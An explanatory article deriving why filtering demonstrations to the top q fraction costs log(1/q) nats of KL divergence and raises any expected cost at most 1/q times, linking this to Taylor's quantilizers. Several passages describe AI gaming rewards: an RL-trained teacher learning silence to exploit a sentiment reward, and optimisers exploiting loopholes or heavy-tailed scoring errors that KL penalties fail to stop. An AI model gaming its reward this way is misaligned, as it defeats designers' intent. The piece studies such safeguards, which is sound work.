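# The divergence cost of keeping the top q fraction of demonstrations

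## Demonstrations, outcome scores and KL divergence

Imitation learning trains a system (the learner) to do a task by copying demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing it. Demonstrations vary in quality, so one natural step is to score each one by its outcome and have the learner copy only the best. This is called filtered imitation.

Suppose a team records 1,000 attempts at moving a box from a bench to a shelf. In each attempt, an operator steers a robot arm by remote control while a second person works at the far end of the bench. The team keeps only the 100 fastest attempts. A learner that copies those 100 should be quicker than the typical operator, but it no longer copies how people usually move boxes. The team therefore needs to know how much the kept attempts differ from the original ones, and what that difference puts at risk.

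Ranking demonstrations by speed is risky when operators slow down for safety. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) deals with industrial robots that work close to people, and bases its proposal on the observation that operators take more care where a catastrophe is possible, for instance by slowing down when the robot comes near a human. A team that keeps only the fastest attempts will tend to filter out this careful behaviour without meaning to.

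### From the base distribution to the kept distribution

The base distribution, P, is the distribution from which the unfiltered demonstrations come. It gives the chance of each possible way of moving the box when these operators do this job in this workshop. The 1,000 recordings are a sample from P, not P itself.

The outcome score, S, is the number used to rank the demonstrations. In the workshop it is speed. In a video game it might be the final points, and elsewhere a reviewer's rating or a pass or fail. The team keeps the top fraction q of demonstrations, here 0.1, and these form the kept set, A. The kept distribution, R, is P with the probability of everything outside A set to zero and the probabilities inside A scaled up by the same factor so that they sum to one.

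S usually leaves something out. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) models this by defining the agent's true performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer has written down, and an implicit reward, which the designer cares about but has not managed to write down. Like the workshop team, Carey's agent ranks human demonstrations by the explicit reward and imitates those in the top fraction q. The team's explicit reward is speed. Its implicit reward includes keeping the arm away from the second person, which the ranking ignores.

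Filtering by speed can also change how often the operator takes each route, even though the filter ignores route. Suppose the operator swung the arm across the second person's end of the bench in 200 of the 1,000 attempts and went around it in the other 800. Going across is shorter, so 50 of the 100 fastest attempts went across. Keeping only those 100 raises the share of such attempts from 20% to 50%.

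The density ratio R(x)/P(x) measures this change. It is how many times more likely a demonstration x is under R than under P, and it can be calculated the same way for a whole class of demonstrations. The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for going across and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for going round. It is zero for any single attempt that the filter discarded.

### KL divergence, worked by hand

A density ratio describes one demonstration or one class of them. To describe the whole move with a single number, take the log of the density ratio and average it over draws from R. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which goes back to a 1951 paper by Kullback and Leibler:

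$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)=\sum_x R(x)\,\log\frac{R(x)}{P(x)}$$

Demonstrations with R(x) = 0 add nothing to the sum. Hazewinkel's *Kullback-Leibler information* gives the same definition with the natural logarithm, and with an integral instead of the sum for continuous distributions.

With only two outcomes the sum has two terms, and the workshop's routes will do as an example.

| Route of the arm | Share under P | Share under R | Density ratio | Log of the ratio | Share under R × log |
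|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Round | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.470 | −0.235 |

The last column adds up to 0.223. One of its terms is necessarily negative, because if some outcomes become more likely, others become less likely. The total can never be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the true frequencies of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model puts them at 50%, 30% and 20%. Two of the three terms are negative, but the total is still positive, at about 0.085.

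R comes first in the KL divergence because the learner's demonstrations come from R, so R is the distribution to average over. With a filter, R is no truer than P, unlike in the weather example, where the first distribution is the truth and the second is an attempt to approximate it. Textbooks usually introduce KL divergence in that second way.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping those in the table lowers it from 0.223 to 0.193. According to a lemma in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022), if two distributions each have two outcomes and the same outcome has a probability of at least one half under both, the divergence is at least as large when the more lopsided distribution comes second. Here that is P, with its 80–20 split. For whole demonstrations, KL(P‖R) is infinite whenever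 the filter discards anything, because the discarded attempts, 900 in this case, are possible under P and impossible under R. It therefore does not measure how strict the filter was.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes KL divergence as an expected amount of evidence. Suppose an observer sees the route of one attempt and wants to know whether it came from the kept pile or the full one. The odds in favour of the kept pile are multiplied by 2.5 if the arm went across and by 0.625 if it went round. When the attempts come from the kept pile, the log of that factor averages 0.223, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 1.25 per attempt. This average is the KL divergence, and the larger it is, the fewer attempts the observer typically needs to identify the kept pile as the source.

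### Nats and bits

The base of the logarithm affects only the unit of KL divergence, which is nats for the natural log and bits for log base 2. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits, so the workshop's 0.223 nats are 0.322 bits.

KL divergence is logarithmic, so a small number of nats can represent a large change in behavior. Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped its KL divergence from the untuned model at 10 nats for a whole conversation in some runs and 20 in others. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum score. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. With the 10-nat cap, it did this some of the time.

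Ten nats correspond to a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They infer that the trained teacher stayed within 10 nats of the model that had learned from human conversation, but was more than 10 nats from real human conversation. A model trained on people's behaviour gives some probability to odd actions those people would not take, and an optimiser can find them. The workshop filter does not have this gap, because P is the distribution of what the operators did, though the gap may appear once the learner fits its own model to the kept attempts.

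### Why anyone measures the move

The case for starting from human demonstrations is that people rarely do disastrous things. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans would cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A learner that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. Their argument relies only on the fact that the demonstrators don't cause the disaster, so it doesn't require an account of what makes the disaster bad.

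Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, construct an imitator that keeps a shortlist of plausible models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. They prove an upper bound on the imitator's probability of causing any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. In their toy example, the imitator stands in for a travel agent whose three clients quit if the restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run.

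How much trust this justifies depends on the outcome in question. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the humans avoid the particular bad outcomes under study, not that they are trustworthy in every respect. Carey quantifies this assumption by calling demonstrations "k-adequate" if the average implicit reward under them is no lower than −k. A small k means that the demonstrators rarely do much harm that the explicit reward misses. In the workshop, if the implicit reward is −1 for every attempt in which the arm passes across the second person's end of the bench and 0 otherwise, its average under P is −0.2, so the full pile is 0.2-adequate for this outcome.

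All of this supports copying people in the proportions in which they act, but a filter changes those proportions. Under R the average charge is 0.5. Every kept attempt is still something an operator did, but a risky habit that appeared in one attempt in five before filtering now appears in one in two. The filtered set therefore deserves less trust than the original demonstrations, and the team needs to know how much less.

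Total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, is simpler than KL divergence but would be a poor substitute. Cohen and colleagues show that when an agent maximises its reward under a cap on total variation distance from the base policy, only reward-optimal actions become more likely than before, even if the base policy imitates the trusted humans perfectly. This is a bad property if the main danger is optimal behaviour for a flawed reward. With KL divergence, an outcome that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible as long as the divergence is finite.

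A limit on KL divergence protects less well against outcomes that are rare under P but not impossible. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under P, raising that to one in a hundred and scaling everything else down slightly to compensate gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats. That is a little less than in the weather example, although the disaster has become 10,000 times more likely. KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one density ratio is enormous. Cohen and colleagues write that a KL penalty keeps very unlikely bad outcomes very unlikely, but that seems right only in a loose sense. Anyone worried about rare disasters also wants an upper bound on the density ratio itself, which a top-q filter provides.

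### What keeping the top fraction costs

This way of limiting an agent comes from work on quantilizers, which are agents that sample from the top q fraction of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as a safer alternative to agents that always pick the highest-ranked action.

If no two demonstrations tie on their score, keeping the top q fraction produces a distribution R whose KL divergence from the base distribution P is exactly log(1/q) nats, whatever the task, the score or the shape of P. Under the same condition, the expected cost under R is at most 1/q times the expected cost under P, for any cost that is never negative. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives this bound as at most 10 times the cost of the base distribution for a quantilizer that draws from the top 10%, and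 at most 100 times for one that draws from the top 1%.

For the workshop, q = 0.1 gives log 10, or about 2.303 nats (3.32 bits), and a cost factor of at most 10. The 0.223 nats in the table is far smaller because it describes only the route. Whole recordings also differ in speed, grip and timing, and grouping different recordings together can lower the divergence between the two piles but cannot raise it.

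The penalty for passing across the second person's end of the bench rose 2.5 times, well below the limit of 10. Suppose instead that one attempt in 1,000 under P ends with the arm hitting the second person, and that every such attempt is among the fastest tenth. Then the rate under R is one in 100, and it cannot be higher, however strongly the ranking by speed favours collisions. Because this limit is a multiple of the operators' own collision rate, it is reassuring only if the team knows that rate to be low enough or has good reason to think it tiny.

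## Scores without ties: why the cost is exactly log(1/q)

The workshop team ranks its attempts by speed, and with a fine enough clock no two attempts take equally long. So suppose that the outcome score S has a continuous distribution under P, and that each recording has one fixed score. As a threshold t rises, the share of P that scores above t falls from one to zero without jumps, so some t leaves exactly the fraction q above it. The demonstrations above that threshold form the kept set A, and P(A) = q. (Ties would put jumps into the fall, and then there might be no threshold that leaves exactly q.)

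The probability inside A totals q, so scaling it up to one means dividing by q:

$$R(x)=\begin{cases}P(x)/q & \text{if } x\in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The density ratio is therefore 1/q for every kept demonstration, and the sum for the KL divergence runs over A alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)=\sum_{x\in A}R(x)\log\frac{R(x)}{P(x)}=\log\frac1q\,\sum_{x\in A}R(x)=\log\frac1q$$

The log of the ratio is the same for every x in A, so its average over A is that same value. If the demonstrations vary continuously, the same steps work with an integral in place of the sum.

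*Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) contains this proof for any event on a finite set. The paper uses it to study rare events, such as a random network containing unusually few triangles. The probability of such an event is hard to compute, so the paper converts it into a divergence that is easier to bound. With a filter, the team instead starts from a probability it chose and computes the divergence from that.

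If an observer sees the whole recording, not just the route, and knows the threshold, each attempt from the kept pile multiplies the observer's odds in favour of that pile by the same factor, which is exactly 10 when q = 0.1.

### What drops out

The divergence depends only on q, not on the shape of the distribution of speeds. Keeping the fastest tenth gives a divergence of 2.303 nats whether they beat the rest by half a second or by half a minute. Replacing the score by its logarithm, or by anything else that preserves the order, doesn't change A, so the divergence stays the same.

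The divergence also depends only on the fraction of demonstrations kept, not on how many are possible. If P is uniform over M demonstrations and the filter keeps K of them, the divergence is log M − log K = log(M/K). Keeping 100 of 1,000 gives the same divergence as keeping 100 million of 1 billion.

| Fraction kept, q | Density ratio on A | KL divergence in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
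| 0.25 | 4 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.303 | 3.322 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.605 | 6.644 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.908 | 9.966 |

Each halving of the kept fraction adds one bit of divergence, however strict the filter already is. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds as much divergence as going from all the demonstrations to the top 10%.

The workshop's routes gave a divergence of only 0.223 nats, and the chain rule for KL divergence accounts for the other 2.08. In the form that *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) gives for a space split into two parts, the total is the divergence between the two splits plus the average divergence within each part, with the first distribution's shares as weights. Treat the shares in the pile as true probabilities again. The filter kept 50 of the 200 attempts that went across, a quarter, so the divergence within that group is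 log 4, or 1.386. It kept 50 of the 800 that went round, one in sixteen, which gives log 16, or 2.773. Half of the kept attempts took each route, so

$$0.223+0.5\times1.386+0.5\times2.773=2.303$$

If attempts had been split evenly between going round and going across, both among those kept and under P, the route would have contributed nothing to the divergence, and the total would still have been log 10. The score affects which aspects of the attempts the divergence comes from but not its total, which depends only on q.

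### The least divergence that reaches the kept set

A team that wants only attempts from A could weight them differently, for instance by copying the fastest more often than the rest. None of these alternatives has a lower KL divergence from P than plain filtering.

To see this, take any distribution R′ that puts all its probability on A, and split its density ratio in two:

$$\frac{R'(x)}{P(x)}=\frac{R'(x)}{R(x)}\cdot\frac{R(x)}{P(x)}=\frac{R'(x)}{R(x)}\cdot\frac1q$$

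Taking logs and averaging over draws from R′ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(R'\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(R'\,\|\,R)+\log\frac1q$$

Here R is P given A. KL(R′‖R) is never negative and is zero only when R′ = R, so log(1/q) is the minimum and only plain filtering attains it. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, prove this for general spaces as well as finite ones. They interpret it as a justification of ordinary conditional probability, because someone who learns that A has happened and changes their beliefs as little as possible in KL terms arrives at P given A.

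If the team copies the fastest 50 of its 100 kept attempts twice as often as the other 50, the faster half has two thirds of the probability instead of one half. KL(R′‖R) is then 0.057 nats, and the total rises from 2.303 to 2.359. If the team copies only the single fastest attempt, KL(R′‖R) is log 100 and the total is log 1,000, or 6.908, the same as if it had kept only the top 0.1% in the first place.

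Another proof shows more directly why an even density ratio is best. It uses the log-sum inequality, which holds for non-negative numbers aᵢ and bᵢ with totals a and b:

$$\sum_i a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i}\;\ge\;a\log\frac ab$$

The two sides are equal only when all the ratios aᵢ/bᵢ are the same. If aᵢ is R′(x) and bᵢ is P(x) for each x in A, the totals are 1 and q, so the right-hand side is log(1/q), and the left-hand side is larger whenever R′(x)/P(x) varies over A. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) applies this argument to text recognition, where software assigns probabilities to many possible strings for a scanned page and a database stores only some of them. The paper keeps the selected strings' probabilities in their original proportions and justifies this by showing that it minimises KL divergence.

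The general theory comes from Csiszár (1975), *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*. He defines the I-projection of a distribution onto a convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members) as the member of the set with the least KL divergence from that distribution. The distributions confined to A form such a set, since any mixture of them is also confined to A. The kept distribution R is the I-projection of P onto this set.

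Csiszár treats KL divergence like a squared distance. For a general convex set, he proves only that KL(R′‖P) is at least KL(R′‖R) + KL(R‖P). With a filter, the two sides are equal because log(R/P) has the same average, log(1/q), under every distribution on A. This is a version of Pythagoras' theorem with the right angle at R. He also notes that KL divergence is not a metric, even when made symmetric by adding both orders.

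### Filtering twice

Suppose the team keeps the fastest tenth of its attempts and later decides to keep only the faster half of those. The survivors are the fastest 5% of the original pile, and

$$\log\frac{1}{0.1}+\log\frac{1}{0.5}=2.303+0.693=2.996=\log\frac{1}{0.05}$$

In general, keeping the top q₂ of the top q₁ gives a KL divergence of log(1/q₁) + log(1/q₂). The divergences of the two steps add because the Pythagorean equality holds with the second kept distribution in the place of R′, though KL divergences do not usually add across successive steps. Csiszár also proves that, where the equality holds, projecting onto a set and then onto a smaller set inside it gives the same result as projecting directly onto the smaller set. The filtered distribution therefore depends only on the final kept set, regardless of any intermediate cuts.

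The divergences also add when the two filters use different scores, provided that q₂ is a share of what the first filter kept. Keeping the fastest tenth and then the smoother half of those gives a divergence of 2.996 nats, even though the result is no longer the top 5% by speed. If the team instead takes both cuts from the full pile and keeps the attempts that pass both, the two fractions don't determine the divergence, and the team has to count how many attempts survive. If speed and smoothness are unrelated, 5% of attempts pass both cuts and the divergence is still 2.996 nats. If fast attempts tend to be jerky, the overlap might be only 1%, which gives 4.605 nats.

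Divergence adds up over repeated rounds in the same way. Suppose each learner reproduces the kept distribution exactly, and the team then filters that learner's attempts to train the next one. Ten rounds of keeping the faster half add up to 10 bits, or 6.931 nats, although each round adds only 1 bit. The last learner would be copying the fastest 1 in 1,024 of the operators' original demonstrations.

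### Why the reverse divergence is infinite

The discarded attempts make KL(P‖R) infinite, and writing out the sum shows where this happens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_{x\in A}P(x)\log q+\sum_{x\notin A}P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{0}$$

The sum over A is q log q, which is −0.230 for q = 0.1. In the other sum, every term with P(x) > 0 is infinite, by the convention t log(t/0) = +∞ for positive t, which Csiszár (2006) states in *A simple proof of Sanov's theorem*. The total is therefore infinite, and so is the symmetric measure obtained by adding the divergences in both orders.

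The infinite divergence means that a single attempt below the threshold is enough for someone watching unfiltered attempts to be certain that they don't come from the kept set. Nine in ten unfiltered attempts fall below the threshold, so this usually happens within the first few.

If a learner follows R with probability 0.999 and otherwise produces one of the discarded attempts, in their original proportions, the reverse divergence KL(P‖·) is finite, at 5.89 nats. It rises to 12.11 nats if the probability of a discarded attempt is one in a million, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The forward divergence barely changes, from 2.292 nats when the probability is 0.001 to 2.303 when it is zero. So the reverse divergence mostly measures how rarely the learner produces discarded attempts. It also cannot compare two ways of weighting the kept attempts, because it is infinite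 for every distribution confined to A.

Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, offers a way to remember how the order of the arguments in a divergence matters. Suppose we want a distribution that minimises a weighted sum of divergences between it and several given distributions. If the unknown distribution comes first in each divergence, the minimiser is a normalised product of the given ones, so an outcome must be plausible under all of them. If it comes second, the minimiser is their weighted average, and being plausible under one of them is enough. Ortega calls these AND and OR. A filter is an AND because a demonstration must be something the operators would do and also score above the threshold.

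### What the nats buy when scores are normal

The shape of the scores drops out of the cost, but it does affect the gain. Suppose speed follows a normal distribution under P, measured in standard deviations (SD) from its mean. The cutoff for the top 10% is then at z = 1.282. The mean of a normal score above a cutoff is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share above it:

$$\frac{\varphi(1.282)}{0.1}=\frac{0.1755}{0.1}=1.755$$

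The filter raises the mean score by 1.755 SD at a divergence of 2.303 nats. At the same divergence, the mean would rise by 1.559 SD if scores were spread evenly over an interval, and by 2.303 SD if they were exponentially distributed, which would give them a longer upper tail.

Exponential reweighting does better on this measure. Instead of cutting, it multiplies the probability of each demonstration by exp(λS), for some positive λ, and rescales the total to one. For normal scores the arithmetic is short. Multiplying exp(−s²/2) by exp(λs) gives exp(−(s−λ)²/2) times the constant exp(λ²/2), so the result is the same bell curve with its mean moved up from 0 to λ. Call the reweighted distribution R_λ. The log of its density ratio is λS − λ²/2, and since S averages λ under R_λ,

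$$\mathrm{KL}(R_\lambda\,\|\,P)=\lambda^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}=\frac{\lambda^2}{2}$$

A gain of 1.755 SD therefore requires a divergence of 1.755²/2 = 1.540 nats, about two thirds of the cut's 2.303 nats. If the team allows the full 2.303 nats, the gain rises to √(2 × 2.303) = 2.146 SD.

| Fraction kept | Cost of the cut (nats) | Gain from the cut (SD) | Cost of the same gain by reweighting (nats) | Gain from reweighting at the cut's cost (SD) |
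|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.798 | 0.318 | 1.177 |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.271 | 0.808 | 1.665 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.755 | 1.540 | 2.146 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 2.665 | 3.552 | 3.035 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 3.367 | 5.669 | 3.717 |

No other method gets the gain for less. If R′ is any distribution whose mean score is λ, then λS − λ²/2 averages λ²/2 under R′, and the argument that worked for the kept set gives

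$$\mathrm{KL}(R'\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(R'\,\|\,R_\lambda)+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}$$

This is a special case of a result in Csiszár. When the constraints fix the averages of some functions, a distribution that meets them is the I-projection if its density ratio has exponential form in those functions. The cut is one possible R′ with a mean of 1.755. Its divergence exceeds the minimum by 0.763 nats, which is its divergence from R_λ.

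This result is consistent with the optimality of plain filtering because the two results apply to different requirements. Filtering gives the smallest divergence when every demonstration must score above t, which is more than the team needs if it only wants a faster average. The two solutions are still closely related. If the requirement is that some large share of the probability lies in A, the solution with the smallest divergence multiplies the probability of everything in A by one constant, and as the required share approaches one, this solution becomes the hard cut. Trésor and Lukashchuk prove a similar limit, in which a penalty on distance from A grows until nothing outside A remains.

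The waste in a hard cut is easiest to see near the threshold, where an attempt just above it becomes ten times as likely and one slightly slower is dropped, although the two are almost equally good. The leak of one in a thousand lowers the mean by about 0.002 SD and the divergence by about 0.010 nats. The team can then restore the mean by weighting the kept attempts very slightly towards the fastest, which adds only about 0.00001 nats. Repeating such trades until none lowers the divergence further leads to the exponential weights, under which about 32% of the copied attempts are ones the filter would have thrown away.

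The expression √(2 log n) also appears in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, as an upper bound on the average maximum of n normal draws. The bound holds for the same reason. Taking the best of n makes no outcome more than n times as likely as before, so its KL divergence from P is at most log n, and no distribution within log n nats of P can have a mean above √(2 log n). For n = 10, the bound is 2.146 and the true average is 1.539. This average is also below the top-10% filter's mean of 1.755, because ten draws sometimes include none from the top 10%.

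Modest changes in each part of a task can add up to the whole divergence. Suppose an attempt consists of 25 movements whose speed scores are independent and equally variable under P, and the overall score is their sum. Keeping the top 10% by the sum raises each movement's mean by only 1.755/√25 = 0.351 of its own SD. *Lower tails via relative entropy* shows that when the parts are independent under the base distribution, their separate divergences add up to no more than the divergence of the whole. Each movement therefore diverges from its original distribution by at most 2.303/25 = 0.092 nats. The divergence is also at least 0.351²/2 = 0.062 nats, the minimum needed to raise the mean by 0.351 SD. Single movements from the two piles would therefore be hard to tell apart. Real movements are rarely independent, however, and the upper limit of 0.092 depends on independence.

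Reweighting has the drawback of making the highest-scoring attempts far more likely than they were under P, which KL divergence hardly reflects. With λ = 1.755, an attempt at the old cutoff becomes about twice as likely, one at 3 SD about 41 times as likely, and one at 4 SD about 240 times as likely, and this ratio keeps growing with the score without limit. If the upper tail of the scores is heavy enough, as with a log-normal distribution, the total weight is infinite for every positive λ and the method fails. The hard cut never makes any attempt more than 1/q times as likely, and it gives the highest mean score of all distributions within that limit.

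## Taylor's quantilizer: why expected cost rises at most 1/q times

Taylor designed quantilizers for goals that leave something out. MIRI gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked action will cause the crash if that pays best. A quantilizer's base distribution might be the actions people could take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. If people almost never crash a market, a quantilizer should rarely do so either, and Taylor's bound makes this precise. MIRI announced her paper in 2015, before the AAAI workshop in Phoenix, which dblp dates to 13 February 2016.

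GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A filter on recorded demonstrations is much easier to build, since the team only has to sort the recordings. The mathematics is the same, with demonstrations in place of actions and speed in place of utility.

In both cases q is a share of probability, not of the list of possible actions. Splitting one dangerous action into a thousand near-identical versions doesn't help it get into the top fraction, because together the versions have only as much probability as the base distribution gives them.

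### The proof

Let C(x) be the cost of demonstration x, which can be any quantity that is never negative, such as damage in dollars or the number of injuries. Since R equals P/q on A and zero elsewhere,

$$\mathbb E_R[C]=\frac1q\sum_{x\in A}P(x)\,C(x)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_{x}P(x)\,C(x)=\frac{\mathbb E_P[C]}{q}$$

The inequality comes from adding the discarded demonstrations back into the sum, which cannot lower it because no cost is negative. The proof uses nothing else about C, so the bound also covers costs nobody on the team has thought of. For q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the bound gives MIRI's limits of 10 and 100 times.

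The left-hand part of the formula also gives the exact rise. If a share w of the base distribution's expected cost lies inside A, the filter multiplies the expected cost by w/q. The filter kept a quarter of the attempts that went across, so w = 0.25 and the penalty rises by a factor of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, as found earlier. If route had nothing to do with speed, w would be 0.1 and the penalty would stay the same. The rise reaches the full 1/q only when w = 1, meaning the filter keeps every costly attempt. A team that doesn't know where its costs lie can't rule this out, so 1/q is the smallest bound it can rely on.

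When a harm either happens or doesn't, its expected cost is the probability that it happens. If that probability is p under P, it is at most p/q under R. This bound is informative only if p is smaller than q, because probabilities never exceed one. Going across has p = 0.2, so with q = 0.1 the bound is 0.2/0.1 = 2.

The bound helps with rare harms, but their base rates are hard to measure. If none of the 1,000 recorded attempts ended in a collision, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate 1,000 attempts would pass without a collision about 5% of the time. The team can then be fairly confident only that the rate under R is below 3 in 100. It would need about 10,000 attempts without a collision to lower that figure to 3 in 1,000.

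MIRI applies the same reasoning to the old worry that an agent which only has to do well enough might build a maximiser, since that is one way of doing well enough. If actions that delegate to a maximiser are very rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer will hardly ever choose them.

### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The proof relies on a limit on the density ratio. If no demonstration becomes more than M times as likely, no expected cost rises by more than a factor of M.

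The converse is also true. If a distribution R′ makes some demonstration x* more than M times as likely as P does, consider a cost that is 1/P(x*) for x* and zero for everything else. Its expected value is 1 under P and R′(x*)/P(x*) under R′, which is more than M. A guarantee that covers every non-negative cost is therefore equivalent to a cap on every density ratio.

The log of the largest density ratio is called the max-divergence, or Rényi divergence of infinite order:

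$$D_\infty(R\,\|\,P)=\log\max_{x}\frac{R(x)}{P(x)}$$

KL divergence is the average of the log density ratio under R, so it can't exceed the max-divergence. The two are equal only when the density ratio is the same for every demonstration that R can produce, as it is for a top-q filter without ties. For such a filter, both equal log(1/q), so the KL divergence also determines the limit on expected cost. With other ways of changing P, a small KL divergence gives no such limit.

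Take the one-in-a-million disaster from the first section again, but raise its probability to 0.2 this time. The KL divergence is

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{10^{-6}}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{1-10^{-6}}=2.441-0.179=2.263$$

This is less than the 2.303 nats of a top-10% filter, yet the disaster is now 200,000 times more likely. The filter could have made it at most ten times more likely, or 1 in 100,000. The average log ratio stays low because four fifths of the draws have a log ratio slightly below zero, so the other fifth can have a large one.

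Making the harm rarer under P helps surprisingly little if KL divergence is the only limit:

| Chance of the harm under P | Highest chance after a top-10% filter | Highest chance within 2.303 nats of P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 9.5% |

Raising the probability of a harm from p to a much larger value ε requires a KL divergence of roughly ε log(ε/p) nats. If the harm is a thousand times rarer to begin with, reaching ε = 0.2 requires only 1.4 more nats.

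### Scores with a heavy tail

A distribution like this is unlikely to arise by accident, but an optimiser will search for one if the harm or the error scores well. Suppose the timing software sometimes fails and records an absurdly high speed, so that under P the score exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. The mean score under P is 2. A score above a million has probability one in a trillion, and such scores average 2 million.

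If an optimiser raises the probability of those scores to 0.001, the mean score rises to about 2,000, at a KL divergence of only 0.020 nats. Nearly all of the gain comes from timing errors. By moving further into the tail, the optimiser can raise the mean without bound while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no KL limit, however tight, prevents this. A top-10% filter also favours attempts with timing errors, but it makes each at most ten times as likely and raises the mean only to 6.3.

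### Penalties in place of a cap

Designers often subtract a penalty for divergence from the score instead of setting a hard limit. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an agent that maximises its expected score minus γ times a Rényi divergence from the base distribution, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α is

$$D_\alpha(R\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb E_R\!\left[\left(\frac{R}{P}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

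Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1 and max-divergence as α grows without limit. For a top-q filter, the ratio of filtered to original probability is 1/q for every demonstration kept, so the divergence is log(1/q) at every order.

The best distribution under a KL penalty is the exponential reweighting from the previous section, with λ = 1/γ, and under a max-divergence penalty it is a quantilizer. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* warns that with any finite Renyi order, the agent may make some actions far more likely than the base distribution does. Order 2 limits only the average density ratio under R. If that average can be 10, as it is for a top-10% filter, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to about 3 in 1,000. This is far below 20%, but still 300 times the filter's limit.

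Even a max-divergence penalty is weaker than a fixed q. Suppose a loophole has a one-in-a-million chance under P and scores 14γ more than all other demonstrations, which score about the same as each other. Exponential reweighting multiplies the odds of the loophole by e^14, or about 1.2 million, which gives it a probability of 55%. Under the max-divergence penalty, the agent takes the loophole every time, because the penalty for doing so is γ log(1,000,000), or 13.8γ, and the gain is 14γ. The result is still a quantilizer, but with q equal to one in a million, because the scores determine q when the designer sets only γ. A team that wants the tenfold limit has to fix q = 0.1.

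A fixed cap also limits rare successes, because it applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* illustrates this with an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. Its imitation of a human solver rarely finishes a puzzle, so a quantilizer built on that imitation is unlikely to finish one either. If the imitation succeeds once in a million tries, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% succeeds at most once in 100,000. A mild filter therefore can't give a team results that its demonstrators almost never achieve.

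### The highest mean score under the cap

By an exchange argument, the top-q filter has the highest mean score of all distributions whose density ratios are at most 1/q.

Let R′ be any distribution within the cap, and let t be the filter's threshold. Since P(A) = q, the cap adds up to exactly 1 over A, so if R′ is below the cap somewhere in A, it must have some probability outside A. Moving a little of that probability to a demonstration in A that is below the cap raises the mean score, because demonstrations outside A score at most t and those in A score more than t. The cap still holds if the amount moved is small enough. Such moves remain possible until R′ reaches the cap throughout A, at which point it equals R.

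The same comparison fits on one line:

$$\mathbb E_R[S]-\mathbb E_{R'}[S]=\sum_x\big(R(x)-R'(x)\big)\big(S(x)-t\big)\;\ge\;0$$

Subtracting t doesn't change the sum because both distributions sum to one. Both factors are nonnegative inside A and nonpositive outside it, so every term of the sum is nonnegative.

Taylor's optimality result follows from this and the equivalence between the cost guarantee and the cap. Among all strategies that cannot raise the expected value of any non-negative cost more than 1/q times, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

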